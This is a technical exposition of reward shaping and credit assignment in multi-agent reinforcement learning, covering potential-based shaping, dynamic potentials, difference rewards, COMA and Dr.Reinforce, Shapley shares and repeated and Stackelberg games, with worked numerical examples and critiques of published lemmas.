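The guarantee can fail when the shaping reward omits the discount factor and is simply $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$. This reward equals $[\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)]+(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$. The first part telescopes in the discounted sum, but the second gives the agent extra reward on every step that ends in a state with high potential. With $\Phi=10$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the extra reward is 1 per step, or a discounted total of 10 if the agent stays there forever.

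Suppose an agent in a state of potential zero can finish its task for a reward of 8, or move to a waiting room with a potential of 10, where the original reward is zero. With the plain difference in potential, it receives 10 on entering the waiting room and zero in every step it stays, so waiting forever is worth 10 and finishing is worth only 8. With the correct formula and a discount factor of 0.9, it receives 9 on entering and −1 in every later step. The discounted sum of these rewards is $9-0.9\times10=0$, so the agent finishes its task.

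The discount factor in the shaping reward must be the one in the agent's own update rule, as Devlin and Kudenko (2012) note in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*. If the designer uses $\gamma_d$ instead of the agent's $\gamma_i$, a reward of $(\gamma_d-\gamma_i)\Phi(s')$ per step doesn't cancel. For a potential of 10, shaping with 0.99 gives an agent that discounts by 0.9 an extra reward of 0.9 per step. Shaping with 0.9 subtracts 0.9 per step from the reward of an agent that discounts by 0.99.

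Agents with different discount factors need different shaping rewards even if they use the same potential. A move from potential 0 to potential 10 should earn an agent with $\gamma=0.9$ a shaping reward of 9, and an agent with $\gamma=0.99$ a reward of 9.9. A single shaping reward for the whole team would be wrong for at least one of these agents.

### Potentials that change during learning

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agents learn more about their environment. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that this leaves the equilibria unchanged if the shaping reward has the time-indexed form $\gamma\,\Phi(s',t')-\Phi(s,t)$, which the football example also needed. The discounted sum of these rewards over the first $H$ steps is $\gamma^H\Phi(s_H,H)-\Phi(s_0,0)$, so the proof for a fixed potential still works if the first term vanishes.

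The potential does not have to converge for the guarantee to hold. Devlin and Kudenko trained an agent in a maze where the shortest route took 41 steps, and gave each state a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In a second version, states further from the goal could receive higher potentials. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, the agents learned the 41-step route in both versions, but more slowly than without shaping.

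As with a fixed potential, the proof needs a bound on the potentials, which the 2012 paper does not state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds this condition for games that never end. Without it, the formula would allow any bonus at all. Suppose a designer wants to pay the row agent $b_t=1$ for each round of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Start with a potential of zero and update it by

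$$\Phi_{t+1} = \frac{\Phi_t+b_t}{\gamma}.$$

Then $\gamma\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t=b_t$, so the bonus has the required form. But after 50 rounds of cooperation at $\gamma=0.9$, the potential is about 1,930. Discounted back to the start, it is still 9.95, the discounted total of the bonuses so far, so the last term in the sum does not vanish. If the game ended there with a final potential of zero, the agent would receive an enormous penalty in the last step that cancelled all the earlier bonuses. The bonuses would then be neutral, but the penalty would probably make learning harder.

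### Value estimates and stored experience

The sum cancels on each trajectory however the potentials are chosen, even if they depend on the whole history. But Bahrpeyma warns that the guarantee then applies to a larger decision problem, whose state includes everything the potential depends on. If the potential depends on the learner's own value estimates, for instance, the larger problem includes the learner. This is a weaker result than preserving the optimal policies of the original environment.

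The difference matters for a learner that keeps one value for each environment state and action. Suppose two actions in some state have original values of 10 and 12. The agent last tried the first action when the state's potential was 2 and the second when it was 7, so it stored shaped values of 8 and 5. The worse action now appears better. In the maze, the random potentials did not depend on which action the agent was about to choose, so this error averaged out. A potential that drifts in one direction can mislead the agent until it has tried both again.

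Many programs also store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the stored shaping rewards. If the program recalculates only the potential of the state the agent entered, the reward for entering a state may no longer cancel the amount subtracted for leaving it. For example, if a state's potential has risen from 4 to 6 but the stored reward for leaving it still subtracts 4, entering and then leaving it adds a net $2\gamma$. If the program recalculates both potentials with the current function, each update uses ordinary potential-based shaping. The optimal policies then stay the same as the potential function changes, but the values do not, and the theorem does not guarantee that the program's estimates will track the changing values.

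These questions also arise for intrinsic motivation, which rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states and can change the optimal policy. Bahrpeyma reports that Forbes and colleagues (2024) convert these rewards into potential-based form, using as the potential the intrinsic reward that the agent can expect to collect in future under its current policy. This potential changes whenever the policy does, so the designer still has to make the amounts match and handle the end of each episode correctly. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) instead analyse intrinsic rewards in a decision problem that includes what the agent has learned so far, an enlargement of the kind Bahrpeyma describes.

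### Potentials that depend on actions

It is often easier to give advice about actions than about states. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore let the potential depend on the action as well. Their "look-ahead" advice adds

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a),$$

where $a'$ is the agent's next action. The sum still telescopes, but the total is now $-\Phi(s_0,a_0)$, and the agent chooses $a_0$.

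Suppose a prisoner's dilemma ends after one step, the final potential is zero, and the designer tries to encourage the row agent to defect by giving it a potential of 2 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Shaping lowers the row agent's payoffs for defecting from 5 and 1 to 3 and −1 and leaves its payoffs for cooperating at 3 and 0. This discourages defection instead, because cooperation is now the best response to defection, and the equilibrium moves to (Cooperate, Defect).

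Wiewiora and colleagues correct this when the agent chooses an action. The shaped value of each action is too low by $\Phi(s,a)$, so the agent should choose the action with the highest

$$Q_{\text{shaped}}(s,a)+\Phi(s,a).$$

In the dilemma, this adds 2 back to the value of defecting. Against a defector, defecting is then worth 1 and cooperating 0, as in the original game. The correction changes how the agent chooses but leaves the shaped rewards as they are, so an agent that maximises those rewards without the correction is still playing a different game from the original.

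Look-back advice adds $\Phi(s,a)$ to the agent's reward for its current action and subtracts $\Phi(s,a)/\gamma$ one step later. By the time the agent makes its next choice, the amount to be subtracted is already fixed, so the agent needs no correction when it compares actions in an infinite game. But if the game ends, no later step subtracts the bonus for the last action. In the one-shot dilemma, look-back advice is therefore just a bonus for the chosen action, and the designer would have to deduct it from the final reward.

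*Shaping Advice in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) extends both forms to potentials that depend on the actions of all the agents. For look-ahead advice, only the dependence on the agent's own action can break the guarantee. If agent $i$'s potential depends on the state and the other agents' current actions, the total shaping reward is $-\Phi_i(s_0,a_{-i,0})$. Agent $i$ cannot influence this total because the agents act at the same time, so it is neutral for the same reason that terms depending only on the other agents' actions are neutral in one-shot games.

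### Turning arbitrary advice into a potential

Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, tried to remove the need to design a potential at all. An expert supplies any reward function $R^\dagger$, such as 1 for moving right or down towards a goal in the bottom right corner. While the agent learns its main task, it also learns a second value function $\Phi(s,a)$ from the negated reward $-R^\dagger$, and the successive estimates of $\Phi$ serve as changing potentials. Once $\Phi$ has settled, it satisfies

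$$\Phi(s,a) = -R^\dagger(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')],$$

so the average shaping reward, $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s',a')]-\Phi(s,a)$, is exactly the expert's reward.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that shaping lowered the value of each action by its *initial* potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$, so the agent would need no correction if every initial potential was zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020), which Harutyunyan co-wrote, showed that the value falls by the initial potential only for the first state and action that the agent visits. From time $t$ onwards the shift is $-\Phi_t(s,a)$, which depends on the current estimate.

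A shorter argument disproves the original claim. The second value function learns from $-R^\dagger$, so once it settles, $-\Phi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted total of the expert's reward after taking action $a$. Subtracting $\Phi$ from the agent's original values therefore has the same effect as adding $R^\dagger$ to its reward, which is the unsafe change the method was supposed to avoid.

Behboudian and colleagues tested the method on a two-by-two grid with $\gamma=0.3$. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and a bad expert gave 1 for every move away from it. From a square next to the goal, entering the goal is worth 1, but stepping away and coming back forever is worth $1/(1-0.3^2)\approx1.10$, because the agent receives the expert's reward every second step. In 50 runs, agents using the original method failed to converge to the shortest route, and more exploration did not help. The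 2015 experiments used only helpful advice, so they could not expose the flaw.

Adding the current $\Phi_t$ back when choosing actions restored the optimal policy, but even with good advice, the corrected agents learned more slowly than agents with no advice. Good advice lowers $\Phi$ over time, so the correction adds a more negative value than the one that shaped the earlier rewards, which discourages the recommended actions.

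Behboudian and colleagues' alternative does not change the reward. Their agent learns its original values $Q$ and the advice values $\Phi$ separately and chooses the action that maximises $Q(s,a)-\xi\,\Phi(s,a)$, where the weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls to zero during training. Good advice sped up learning in a larger grid and in a pole-balancing task, and bad advice no longer prevented the agent from finding the shortest route in the small grid. But how fast the weight should fall depended on the quality of the advice. In the small grid, it reached zero after about 50 episodes for good advice and 5 for bad advice, and a designer may not know in advance which kind they have. With several agents, this approach cannot change the equilibrium set because it does not change any reward, although it may affect which equilibrium the agents learn.

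### Rewards that reveal hidden information

The telescoping identity relates the returns of given policies, but it does not guarantee that the agents have the same policies available before and after shaping. If an agent cannot observe the full state but sees its rewards during play, it may be able to infer hidden information from a shaping reward and use policies that were previously impossible.

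In one betting game, agent 2 first decides whether to bet or stay out. If it bets, a hidden coin lands heads or tails and agent 1 guesses the result. Agent 2 loses 3 if the guess is right and wins 5 if it is wrong. Agent 1's payoff is the negative of agent 2's. If agent 2 stays out, both earn zero. Agent 1 can be right only half the time, so agent 2 gains 1 on average by betting and bets in every equilibrium.

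The designer now shapes agent 1's reward with a potential of 5 for the state in which the coin has landed heads, and zero for every other state. Agent 1 receives $5\gamma$ if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it sees this reward before guessing, it can always guess correctly. Agent 2 would then lose exactly 3 by betting, so in every equilibrium it stays out. Agent 2's equilibrium behaviour has changed even though the designer did not change agent 2's reward, the shaping rewards still cancel by the end of each game, and the final potential is zero as required.

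One repair is to use the shaping reward only for training updates and keep it out of the information agents use to choose actions during play. The other is to calculate each agent's potential only from what that agent has already observed. In the betting game, agent 1's potential would then have to be the same for heads and tails, so agent 1 could learn nothing about the coin from its shaping reward.

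## Counterfactual terms and difference rewards

A potential rewards an agent for progress, but it doesn't tell an agent how much of a shared reward is due to its own action. In a team of a hundred, the other ninety-nine agents cause most of the variation in the reward. A common remedy is to subtract what the team would have earned without the agent's contribution. If $G$ is the team's reward and $c_i$ is a fixed default action, the *difference reward* is

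$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}).$$

### One-shot team games

The subtracted part depends only on $a_{-i}$, so it is an others-only term and is neutral in a one-shot game. The Nash, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same as when every agent receives $G$. Garrido-Merchán proves part of this, namely that the pure equilibria and the improving moves stay the same. The default can be anything fixed, even an action the agent cannot take.

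The idea comes from work at NASA in the 1990s. In *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999) called it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film about a man who sees what the world would be like if he had never existed. They wanted a system to be "factored", meaning that a change by one agent raises its own utility if and only if it raises the team's.

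They tested the idea on a bar that is enjoyable only when moderately full. Each week, 168 agents each choose one of seven nights, and a night with $x$ visitors adds $x e^{-x/6}$ to the team's reward. This is highest at six visitors, so there are four times as many agents as would be ideal. The best arrangement overcrowds one night with 132 agents and puts six on each of the others.

Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards: the team reward, the difference reward with "attend no night" as the default, and an equal share of the reward from the agent's own night. Agents reached the optimum with the team reward and the difference reward, but they took 6,500 weeks with the team reward, more than 30 times as long as with the difference reward. With equal shares, the agents spread evenly over the week. In a typical run, the team's reward after 2,000 weeks was 13.05 with the difference reward,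 6.01 with the team reward and 3.25 with equal shares.

Equal shares do badly because they can reward an agent for lowering the total. Under the formula, a seventh visitor lowers the night's total by about 0.03 but still receives a share of 0.31. With 24 agents on every night, each receives about 0.018 and would receive 0.016 by switching nights, so the even spread is an equilibrium. The even spread is not an equilibrium under the team reward, because moving one agent to another night would raise the total by about 0.006. Equal shares therefore change the equilibria even though they add up to the team reward.

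The difference reward preserves the equilibria of each week's game, so its advantage over the team reward is in learning. It removes most of the variation that other agents cause, and an agent can calculate it from the attendance on its own night.

*Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2001) introduced a variant called the aristocrat utility, which replaces the default action with an average over the agent's possible actions. If the weights in this average are fixed, the subtracted part is still an others-only term. But if the weights are the agent's current action probabilities, and the designer updates them whenever the policy changes, the expected reward is zero under every policy, because the agent's average reward is subtracted from itself. Every joint policy is then an equilibrium. Subtracting this kind of average can help a learning algorithm, but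 the result cannot serve as the reward that defines the game.

### Agents with different rewards

In a general-sum game there is no team reward to start from. A designer can instead keep agent $i$'s own reward and add its counterfactual effect on everyone else:

$$r_i'(a) = r_i(a) + \sum_{j\ne i}\big[r_j(a) - r_j(c_i,a_{-i})\big].$$

The terms $r_i(a)$ and $r_j(a)$ add up to the total reward of all agents, and the subtracted terms do not depend on agent $i$'s action. In a one-shot game, agent $i$ therefore chooses as if its reward were that total. This generally changes the equilibria, just as adding the other agents' rewards with full weight does.

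Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments in auctions work the same way. Each bidder pays for the loss its presence causes the others. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, one bidder values item A at 6, another values item B at 5, and a third values the pair at 9 but either item alone at nothing. The auctioneer sells A to the first bidder and B to the second, for a total value of 11. Without the first bidder, the pair would have gone to the third, and the others would have obtained a total value of 9. With the first bidder present they obtain 5, so the first bidder pays the difference of 4 for an item it values at 6, a net gain of 2.

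That surplus of 2 is the total value, 11, minus the 9 available without the first bidder. The bidder cannot influence the 9, so its surplus is highest when the total is highest, and it has no reason to misstate its value. In the formula above, the action is a bid and the default action is not bidding.

In the auction, every bidder faces the same rule and the auctioneer picks the best allocation. A reward designer may lack these safeguards. If the designer adds the counterfactual term to every agent's reward, the agents are in effect playing a team game, which can still have inefficient equilibria. If the designer changes only one agent's reward, the other agents can exploit that agent.

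The prisoner's dilemma shows the second problem. Suppose the designer changes only the row agent's reward and takes defection as the default. The row agent's payoffs become:

| Row agent's action | Column agent cooperates | Column agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3+(3-0)=6$ | $0+(5-1)=4$ |
| **Defect** | $5+(0-0)=5$ | $1+(1-1)=1$ |

The row agent now does better by cooperating, whichever action the column agent takes. The column agent still defects, so the only equilibrium is (Cooperate, Defect), as it was when the row agent received the sum of both rewards.

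If cooperation were the default, the row agent would get 3 and 0 for cooperating and 2 and −3 for defecting. Cooperating would still be better, by 1 in the first case and 3 in the second, so the row agent would make the same choice.

If agent $i$'s actions never affect the others' rewards in the same step, every bracketed term in the formula is zero and the game is unchanged, even if it has many steps.

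### Effects that arrive later

In the cleaning example, agent 1 can give up a reward of 1 to clean a workspace, which lets agent 2 earn 3 in the next step. Because agent 2's gain comes a step later, the one-step counterfactual term is zero, and agent 1 still doesn't clean.

A term based on agent 2's long-run value is agent 2's expected return after agent 1's actual action, minus agent 2's expected return if agent 1 had taken the default action of not cleaning. Adding this term to agent 1's reward raises agent 1's return from cleaning by 2.7, as much as adding all of agent 2's reward would, so agent 1 cleans.

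A designer who wants to leave the game alone may welcome a term that ignores later effects. In a team game it is a defect. Suppose the two agents in the cleaning example share the team reward $G=r_1+r_2$, and agent 1 receives a difference reward in each step:

| Reward and action | First step | Second step | Discounted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Team reward, clean** | −1 | 3 | 1.7 |
| **Team reward, do not clean** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
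| **Difference reward, clean** | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Difference reward, do not clean** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cleaning is best for the team, but the difference reward makes agent 1 stop cleaning. If agent 1 cleans in the first step, the team earns 3 in the second step whatever agent 1 does then, so the difference reward subtracts all 3. The counterfactual replaces only agent 1's current action and keeps the earlier cleaning. The discounted total of the subtracted term is therefore 2.7 if agent 1 cleans and 0 if it doesn't. Agent 1's choice affects this total, so the change in reward is not neutral.

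Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, prove that difference rewards preserve the order of an agent's *rewards* in every state. But equilibria depend on returns. In the cleaning example, cleaning has the lower immediate reward under both schemes, yet the order of the returns reverses. Mannion and colleagues also claim that actions leading to an equilibrium under the team reward do so under the difference reward, which can be relied on only when later consequences don't matter. Their experiment met that condition because each episode had a single move. Over 50 runs, 100 agents with difference rewards found 16 of the 19 Pareto-optimal outcomes, while agents with the plain team reward found none.

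Wolpert and colleagues had already dealt with delayed effects in 1999. They define an agent's *effect set* as everything in the system, at any time, that the agent's initial state influences. The counterfactual sets these quantities to fixed values. The remaining quantities are by definition outside the agent's influence, so the subtracted amount doesn't depend on what the agent does. In the cleaning example, the counterfactual would have to fix the later condition of the workspace as well as agent 1's action.

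The altered history doesn't have to be physically possible, so the designer doesn't have to simulate how the system would have developed without the agent. But the designer has to know what the agent affects (its effect set), and the theorem assumes deterministic dynamics. In the bar experiment, Wolpert and colleagues used the agent's own future choices as an approximation of the effect set.

### A long-run difference reward as a potential

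Potential-based shaping offers another repair. Let $W_i(s)$ be the team's expected return from state $s$ if agent $i$ takes its default action in every step from then on, while the others keep to their policies. Give agent $i$ the reward

$$G(s,a)+\gamma W_i(s')-W_i(s).$$

On average, this reward is how much more the team gains if agent $i$ takes its current action instead of the default, assuming it takes the default afterwards in both cases. It is a difference reward that includes later consequences, and it also equals the team reward plus a shaping reward with potential $W_i$. So if the potential is bounded and is zero when the game ends, agent $i$ has the same best responses as under $G$.

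In the cleaning example, $W_1$ is 3 when the workspace is clean in the second step and zero otherwise. Cleaning immediately earns agent 1 $-1+0.9\times3=1.7$. In the second step, the team reward of 3 and the subtracted potential of 3 cancel. Agent 1 therefore gets credit for the later benefit when it cleans.

Estimating $W_i$ is difficult because it requires a simulator or a second learned value function. $W_i$ also depends on the other agents' policies, so it changes as those agents learn and must follow the rule for potentials that change over time.

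### Counterfactual as Potential and DRiP

Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014), in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, use a simpler potential that requires no forecast. Their method, *Counterfactual as Potential* (CaP), sets the potential to $\Phi_i(s)=G(s_{-i})$, the team reward for the current state with agent $i$ removed. Agents receive the team reward plus the usual shaping reward, and an extra transition at the end of each episode brings the potential to zero. CaP therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the team reward. $\Phi_i$ is a fixed function of the joint state, but each agent observes only its own position, so the potential of a position appears to vary as the others move. Devlin and colleagues therefore rely on the theorem for potentials that change over time.

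The second method, DRiP, adds a hand-designed potential to the difference reward. DRiP preserves the equilibria of the game with difference rewards, but these may differ from the equilibria of the game with the team reward.

Difference rewards change the equilibria of some stochastic games, as the cleaning example shows. Devlin and colleagues infer that such environments must exist from Ng and colleagues' proof that only potential-based terms are always safe, but this inference has a gap. The proof fixes the added term and then chooses an original reward for which that term is unsafe. With difference rewards, the added term is calculated from the original reward, so the two cannot vary separately. In one-shot team games, difference rewards are always safe, even though they are never potential-based in any interesting sense.

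Neither of the two test environments has this problem. In the first, 100 agents move between five sections of a beach, each of which is best with seven visitors. In the second, four agents move around a grid to observe points of interest. The subtracted part of the difference reward depends only on where the *other* agents are. An agent cannot affect this part, because it cannot move the others and they cannot respond to its position, which they don't observe. The team reward and the difference reward therefore have the same equilibria with the policies available to the learners, and the results compare how well agents learn with each reward.

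In the beach problem, Devlin and colleagues ran each method 30 times for 20,000 episodes. With one move per episode, agents using DRiP converged 23.8 times faster than agents using difference rewards alone. But DRiP's potential directed each agent to a particular section, in an arrangement close to the known optimum, so much of the speed-up came from this hint. CaP needed no hint and did better than the team reward alone, though worse than the team reward with the hint. With five moves per episode, CaP did better than the team reward with or without the hint.

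A poor potential that encouraged slight overcrowding lowered final performance, but difference-reward agents using it still did as well as team-reward agents using their best potential. In the larger grid, with 100 by 100 cells and a 5 percent chance that an action failed, DRiP used a potential that only encouraged agents to leave the centre. Its final performance was 196 percent better than with difference rewards alone. Difference rewards alone did worse there than rewarding each agent for its own observations.

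Adding CaP's potential to a difference reward usually led to worse performance than using the difference reward alone. Devlin and colleagues attribute this to extra noise, since both terms carry the same information about the other agents.

### Baselines are not rewards

A learning algorithm can also use a counterfactual without putting it into the reward. *Policy-gradient* methods adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions according to the returns that followed them. The returns are noisy, so the algorithm usually subtracts a reference value, called a baseline, before each adjustment. If the baseline $b$ does not depend on the agent's own action, its average contribution is

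$$\sum_{a_i} b\,\nabla\pi_i(a_i\mid s) = b\,\nabla\!\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=b\,\nabla 1=0,$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The baseline reduces the noise and leaves the expected adjustment the same.

COMA, the method of *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), uses a counterfactual baseline. A central value estimator, or critic, learns the team's expected return $Q(s,a)$ after each joint action. The baseline averages this value over agent $i$'s possible actions while holding the others' actions fixed:

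$$A_i(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\sum_{b_i}\pi_i(b_i\mid s)\,Q(s,(b_i,a_{-i})).$$

*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this baseline does not bias the gradient because it does not depend on agent $i$'s action. Because the average uses the agent's current probabilities, every policy would be equally good if the designer used $A_i$ as a reward. COMA avoids this problem by using $A_i$ only to weight each adjustment. The agents' reward is still $G$, so the game and its equilibria stay the same.

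COMA also counts later effects, because $Q$ includes them. In the team version of the cleaning example, cleaning is worth 1.7 and not cleaning is worth 0. If agent 1 currently cleans half the time, cleaning has an advantage of +0.85 and not cleaning has an advantage of −0.85, so agent 1 learns to clean. These values assume an accurate critic. In tests on controlling StarCraft units, COMA improved on other multi-agent methods that used critics.

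Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2020), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, argue that a critic of joint actions is hard to learn, especially with many agents. Their method, Dr.Reinforce, computes a difference reward at each step, using an average over the agent's current policy in place of a default action. It sums these difference rewards from the current step onwards and uses the total in the policy gradient. Castellini and colleagues conclude in a lemma that this is equivalent to subtracting an unbiased baseline.

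The lemma is wrong when actions influence later states, because the term it treats as a baseline includes counterfactual rewards from those states and so depends on the action that the algorithm is evaluating. Only the current step's difference reward contributes to the expected adjustment. In any later state, the agent draws its action from the same probabilities that the counterfactual average uses, so the expected difference reward there is zero.

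The cleaning example shows the error. If agent 1 cleans half the time, its difference reward in the first step is −0.5 for cleaning and +0.5 for not cleaning. The second step adds zero in both cases, so Dr.Reinforce trains agent 1 to stop cleaning, even though the team does best when it cleans. The paper's convergence theorem depends on the same lemma. A safe version would keep the full team return and subtract only the current step's counterfactual average.

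Castellini and colleagues nevertheless report good results on a task in which agents spread out over landmarks on a 10-by-10 grid. The team's reward depended on each landmark's distance from its nearest agent. Dr.Reinforce learned policies with high returns at every team size tested, and a version with a learned reward model outperformed COMA. These results don't conflict with the cleaning example. A step towards a landmark raises the reward at once, so a method that responds only to immediate effects can succeed here.

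### Rewards for influencing others

Some counterfactual terms depend on the agent's own action and are meant to change what it does. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), by Natasha Jaques and co-authors, proposes rewarding an agent for affecting what another agent does. In the basic version, agent 2 sees agent 1's action before choosing its own. Agent 1 gets a larger reward the more agent 2's action probabilities after agent 1's actual action differ from their average over the actions agent 1 might have taken.

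Suppose agent 1 earns 1 for going left and 0 for going right, and agent 2 copies agent 1's action. Under the original reward, agent 1's best response is to go left every time. This earns no influence reward, because agent 2's behaviour then never differs from its average. If agent 1 goes left with probability $p$, the influence reward is $-\ln p$ for going left and $-\ln(1-p)$ for going right, so the rarer action earns more. With equal weight on the original and influence rewards, agent 1's best response is to go left about 73 percent of the time. Its average total reward rises from 1 to 1.31, but it now goes right, for an original reward of 0, about 27 percent of the time. Going left every time, with agent 2 copying, is therefore no longer an equilibrium.

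A difference reward depends on whether an action helps the team, while this influence reward depends only on how much the other agent's behaviour changes. Harmful and helpful influence can therefore receive the same reward, so the original reward must distinguish the two. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar bonus for affecting the other agents' next states, with a weight that sets the bonus's importance relative to the team reward.

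### Redistributing a reward over time

Reward redistribution aims to make delayed rewards easier to learn from by giving them earlier. *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (2025) includes a theorem for a single agent that may not observe the full state. If two versions of a problem have the same dynamics and give every trajectory the same total reward, they have the same optimal policies.

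The best-response step extends the result to games in which each agent's discounted total reward on every trajectory is the same as before the change, as long as agents can't infer hidden information from the earlier rewards.

*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) applies redistribution to conversations in which the original reward $R$ arrives only at the end. A potential rises when a turn makes progress, and it is zero before the first turn and after the last. If the potentials after the first two turns of a three-turn conversation are 0.4 and 0.7, and $R=1$, the three turns earn 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, which still add up to 1. The paper uses the plain difference between successive potentials, which is safe because $\gamma=1$.

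### Redistributing a reward between agents

Dividing a team reward between agents is riskier. The equal shares in the bar experiment added up to the team reward but still produced a bad equilibrium, so each agent's share must also give that agent the same incentives as the team reward.

*Redistributing Rewards Across Time and Agents for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives each agent the original team reward plus its own redistributed reward $r_{i,t}$. The paper claims that this addition is potential-based shaping that preserves optimal policies and the direction of the policy gradient. The claim holds only if each agent's $r_{i,t}$ cancels over time, except for an amount that the agent cannot influence. Rewards can divide the team's earnings correctly without meeting this condition.

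The Shapley value, a standard way to divide a group's earnings, fails for this reason. It gives each agent its average contribution over all the orders in which the agents could join the team. Garrido-Merchán describes a team of three that earns 14 together. The Shapley shares are about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14, while the difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. When the credits serve as learning targets, he regards it as an advantage that the Shapley shares add up to exactly what the team earned.

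That advantage can mean that the team optimum is no longer an equilibrium. Suppose agent 1 can run a machine and agent 2 can load it. Running it empty loses the team 3, running it loaded earns 2, and anything else earns nothing. Under the team reward, running a loaded machine is an equilibrium. Agent 1's Shapley share when both act is its average contribution over the two joining orders, with an absent agent doing nothing. It contributes −3 if it joins first and 2 if it joins second, for an average of −0.5. Agent 1 can earn 0 by leaving the machine off, so running the loaded machine is not an equilibrium under Shapley shares. The difference reward holds agent 2's actual action fixed, so agent 1 receives 2 for running the loaded machine, and the team optimum remains an equilibrium.

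## Repeated play, commitment and agents that anticipate learning

The difference reward leaves the equilibria of a one-shot team game unchanged because the subtracted term depends only on the other agents' actions, which they choose at the same time as the agent chooses its own. This argument fails when the others can respond to the agent, whether by remembering earlier rounds, seeing its policy before choosing their own, or learning from its behaviour. The agent can then influence the subtracted term through their actions.

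### A deduction for the other agent's cooperation

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma forever with $\gamma=0.6$, and the designer subtracts 1 from agent 1's reward whenever agent 2 cooperates. Against a cooperator, agent 1 now earns 2 for cooperating and 4 for defecting, instead of 3 and 5. Its payoffs against a defector stay the same. Defecting still gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, so mutual defection is still the only equilibrium of a single round.

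In the original repeated game, both agents could also cooperate until somebody defected and then defect for good. The deduction removes that equilibrium:

| Agent 1's behaviour | Original return | Total deduction | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep cooperating** | 7.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| **Defect at once** | 6.5 | 1 | 5.5 |

Agent 1 loses 1 in every round in which agent 2 cooperates, but it can limit this loss to one round by defecting. A different threat would not help, because agent 1 can always earn at least 1 per round by defecting, which makes permanent defection agent 2's harshest possible punishment.

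The deduction doesn't affect the immediate gain from defecting, which is 2. It does affect the cost of the punishment. Mutual cooperation used to pay agent 1 2 more per round than mutual defection and now pays only 1 more. If this difference is $\ell$, cooperation is worthwhile for agent 1 when

$$2 \le \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\ell.$$

The critical discount factor is therefore 1/2 before the change and 2/3 after it. A deduction of 2 would make mutual cooperation worth no more than mutual defection, so no amount of patience would sustain cooperation. Giving agent 1 a bonus of 1 whenever agent 2 cooperates would lower agent 1's critical discount factor to 2/5.

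If the agents' policies ignore history, agent 2's future cooperation does not depend on what agent 1 does, and the deduction is still neutral.

A known last round also removes the effect in this game, at least for subgame-perfect equilibria. Both agents defect in the last round whatever happened earlier, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* discusses this result, usually called the chainstore paradox. The result relies on the single round having only one equilibrium. In a finitely repeated battle of the sexes, an agent can threaten to switch to the equilibrium that the other likes less, and an others-only term can change which equilibrium that is.

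In the decomposition of two-by-two games in *Representation Theory of the Symmetric Group in Voting Theory and Game Theory* (2015), four of the eight payoff dimensions determine the Nash outcome, two have no strategic effect, and two govern other features of behaviour. The last four dimensions are the others-only terms. For each agent, they consist of a constant, which has no strategic effect, and an amount that varies with the other agent's action, which can matter in repeated play.

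### Moving first

In a Stackelberg game, one agent, the leader, commits to a policy, and the other, the follower, sees it before choosing. The leader picks the row in this game, and its payoff comes first:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both agents choose at the same time, D is better for the leader whatever the follower does. The follower's best response to D is R, so (D, R) is the only equilibrium and the leader earns 1. If the leader can commit to an action, it prefers U, because the follower then plays L and the leader earns 2.

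Subtracting 2 from the leader's reward whenever the follower plays L makes the leader's payoff 0 for U and 1 for D, whatever the follower plays. D is still better by 1 in each column, so the simultaneous equilibrium is the same. But committing to U now earns 0 and committing to D earns 1, so the best pure commitment changes from U to D.

The leader can do better by committing to a mixture. This game is an example from Garrido-Merchán with all the leader's payoffs lowered by 1, and he shows that the best commitment is an even mixture. The follower is then indifferent and, by the usual convention, breaks the tie in the leader's favour by playing L. This earns the leader 2.5 in the table above but 0.5 after the deduction, so a leader who can randomise also switches to D. Pure commitment to U stops being best once the deduction exceeds 1, and the even mixture once it exceeds 1.5.

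An others-only term is harmless in the *follower's* reward because it depends only on the leader's action, which is already fixed when the follower chooses. The follower therefore responds to each commitment as before, and the leader has no reason to change its commitment.

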